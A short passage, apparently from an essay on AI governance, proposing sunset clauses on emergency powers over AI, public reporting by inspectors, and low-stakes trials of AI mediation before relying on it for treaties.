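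It doesn't justify spending nothing on institutions, and some measures serve both purposes. The law could make emergency powers over AI expire unless a parliament renews them, which would make it harder for a government to keep them after the emergency. Inspectors could report to the public as well as to ministers. Officials could also test AI mediation on local questions, where a bad result would do little damage, before anyone relies on it for a treaty.
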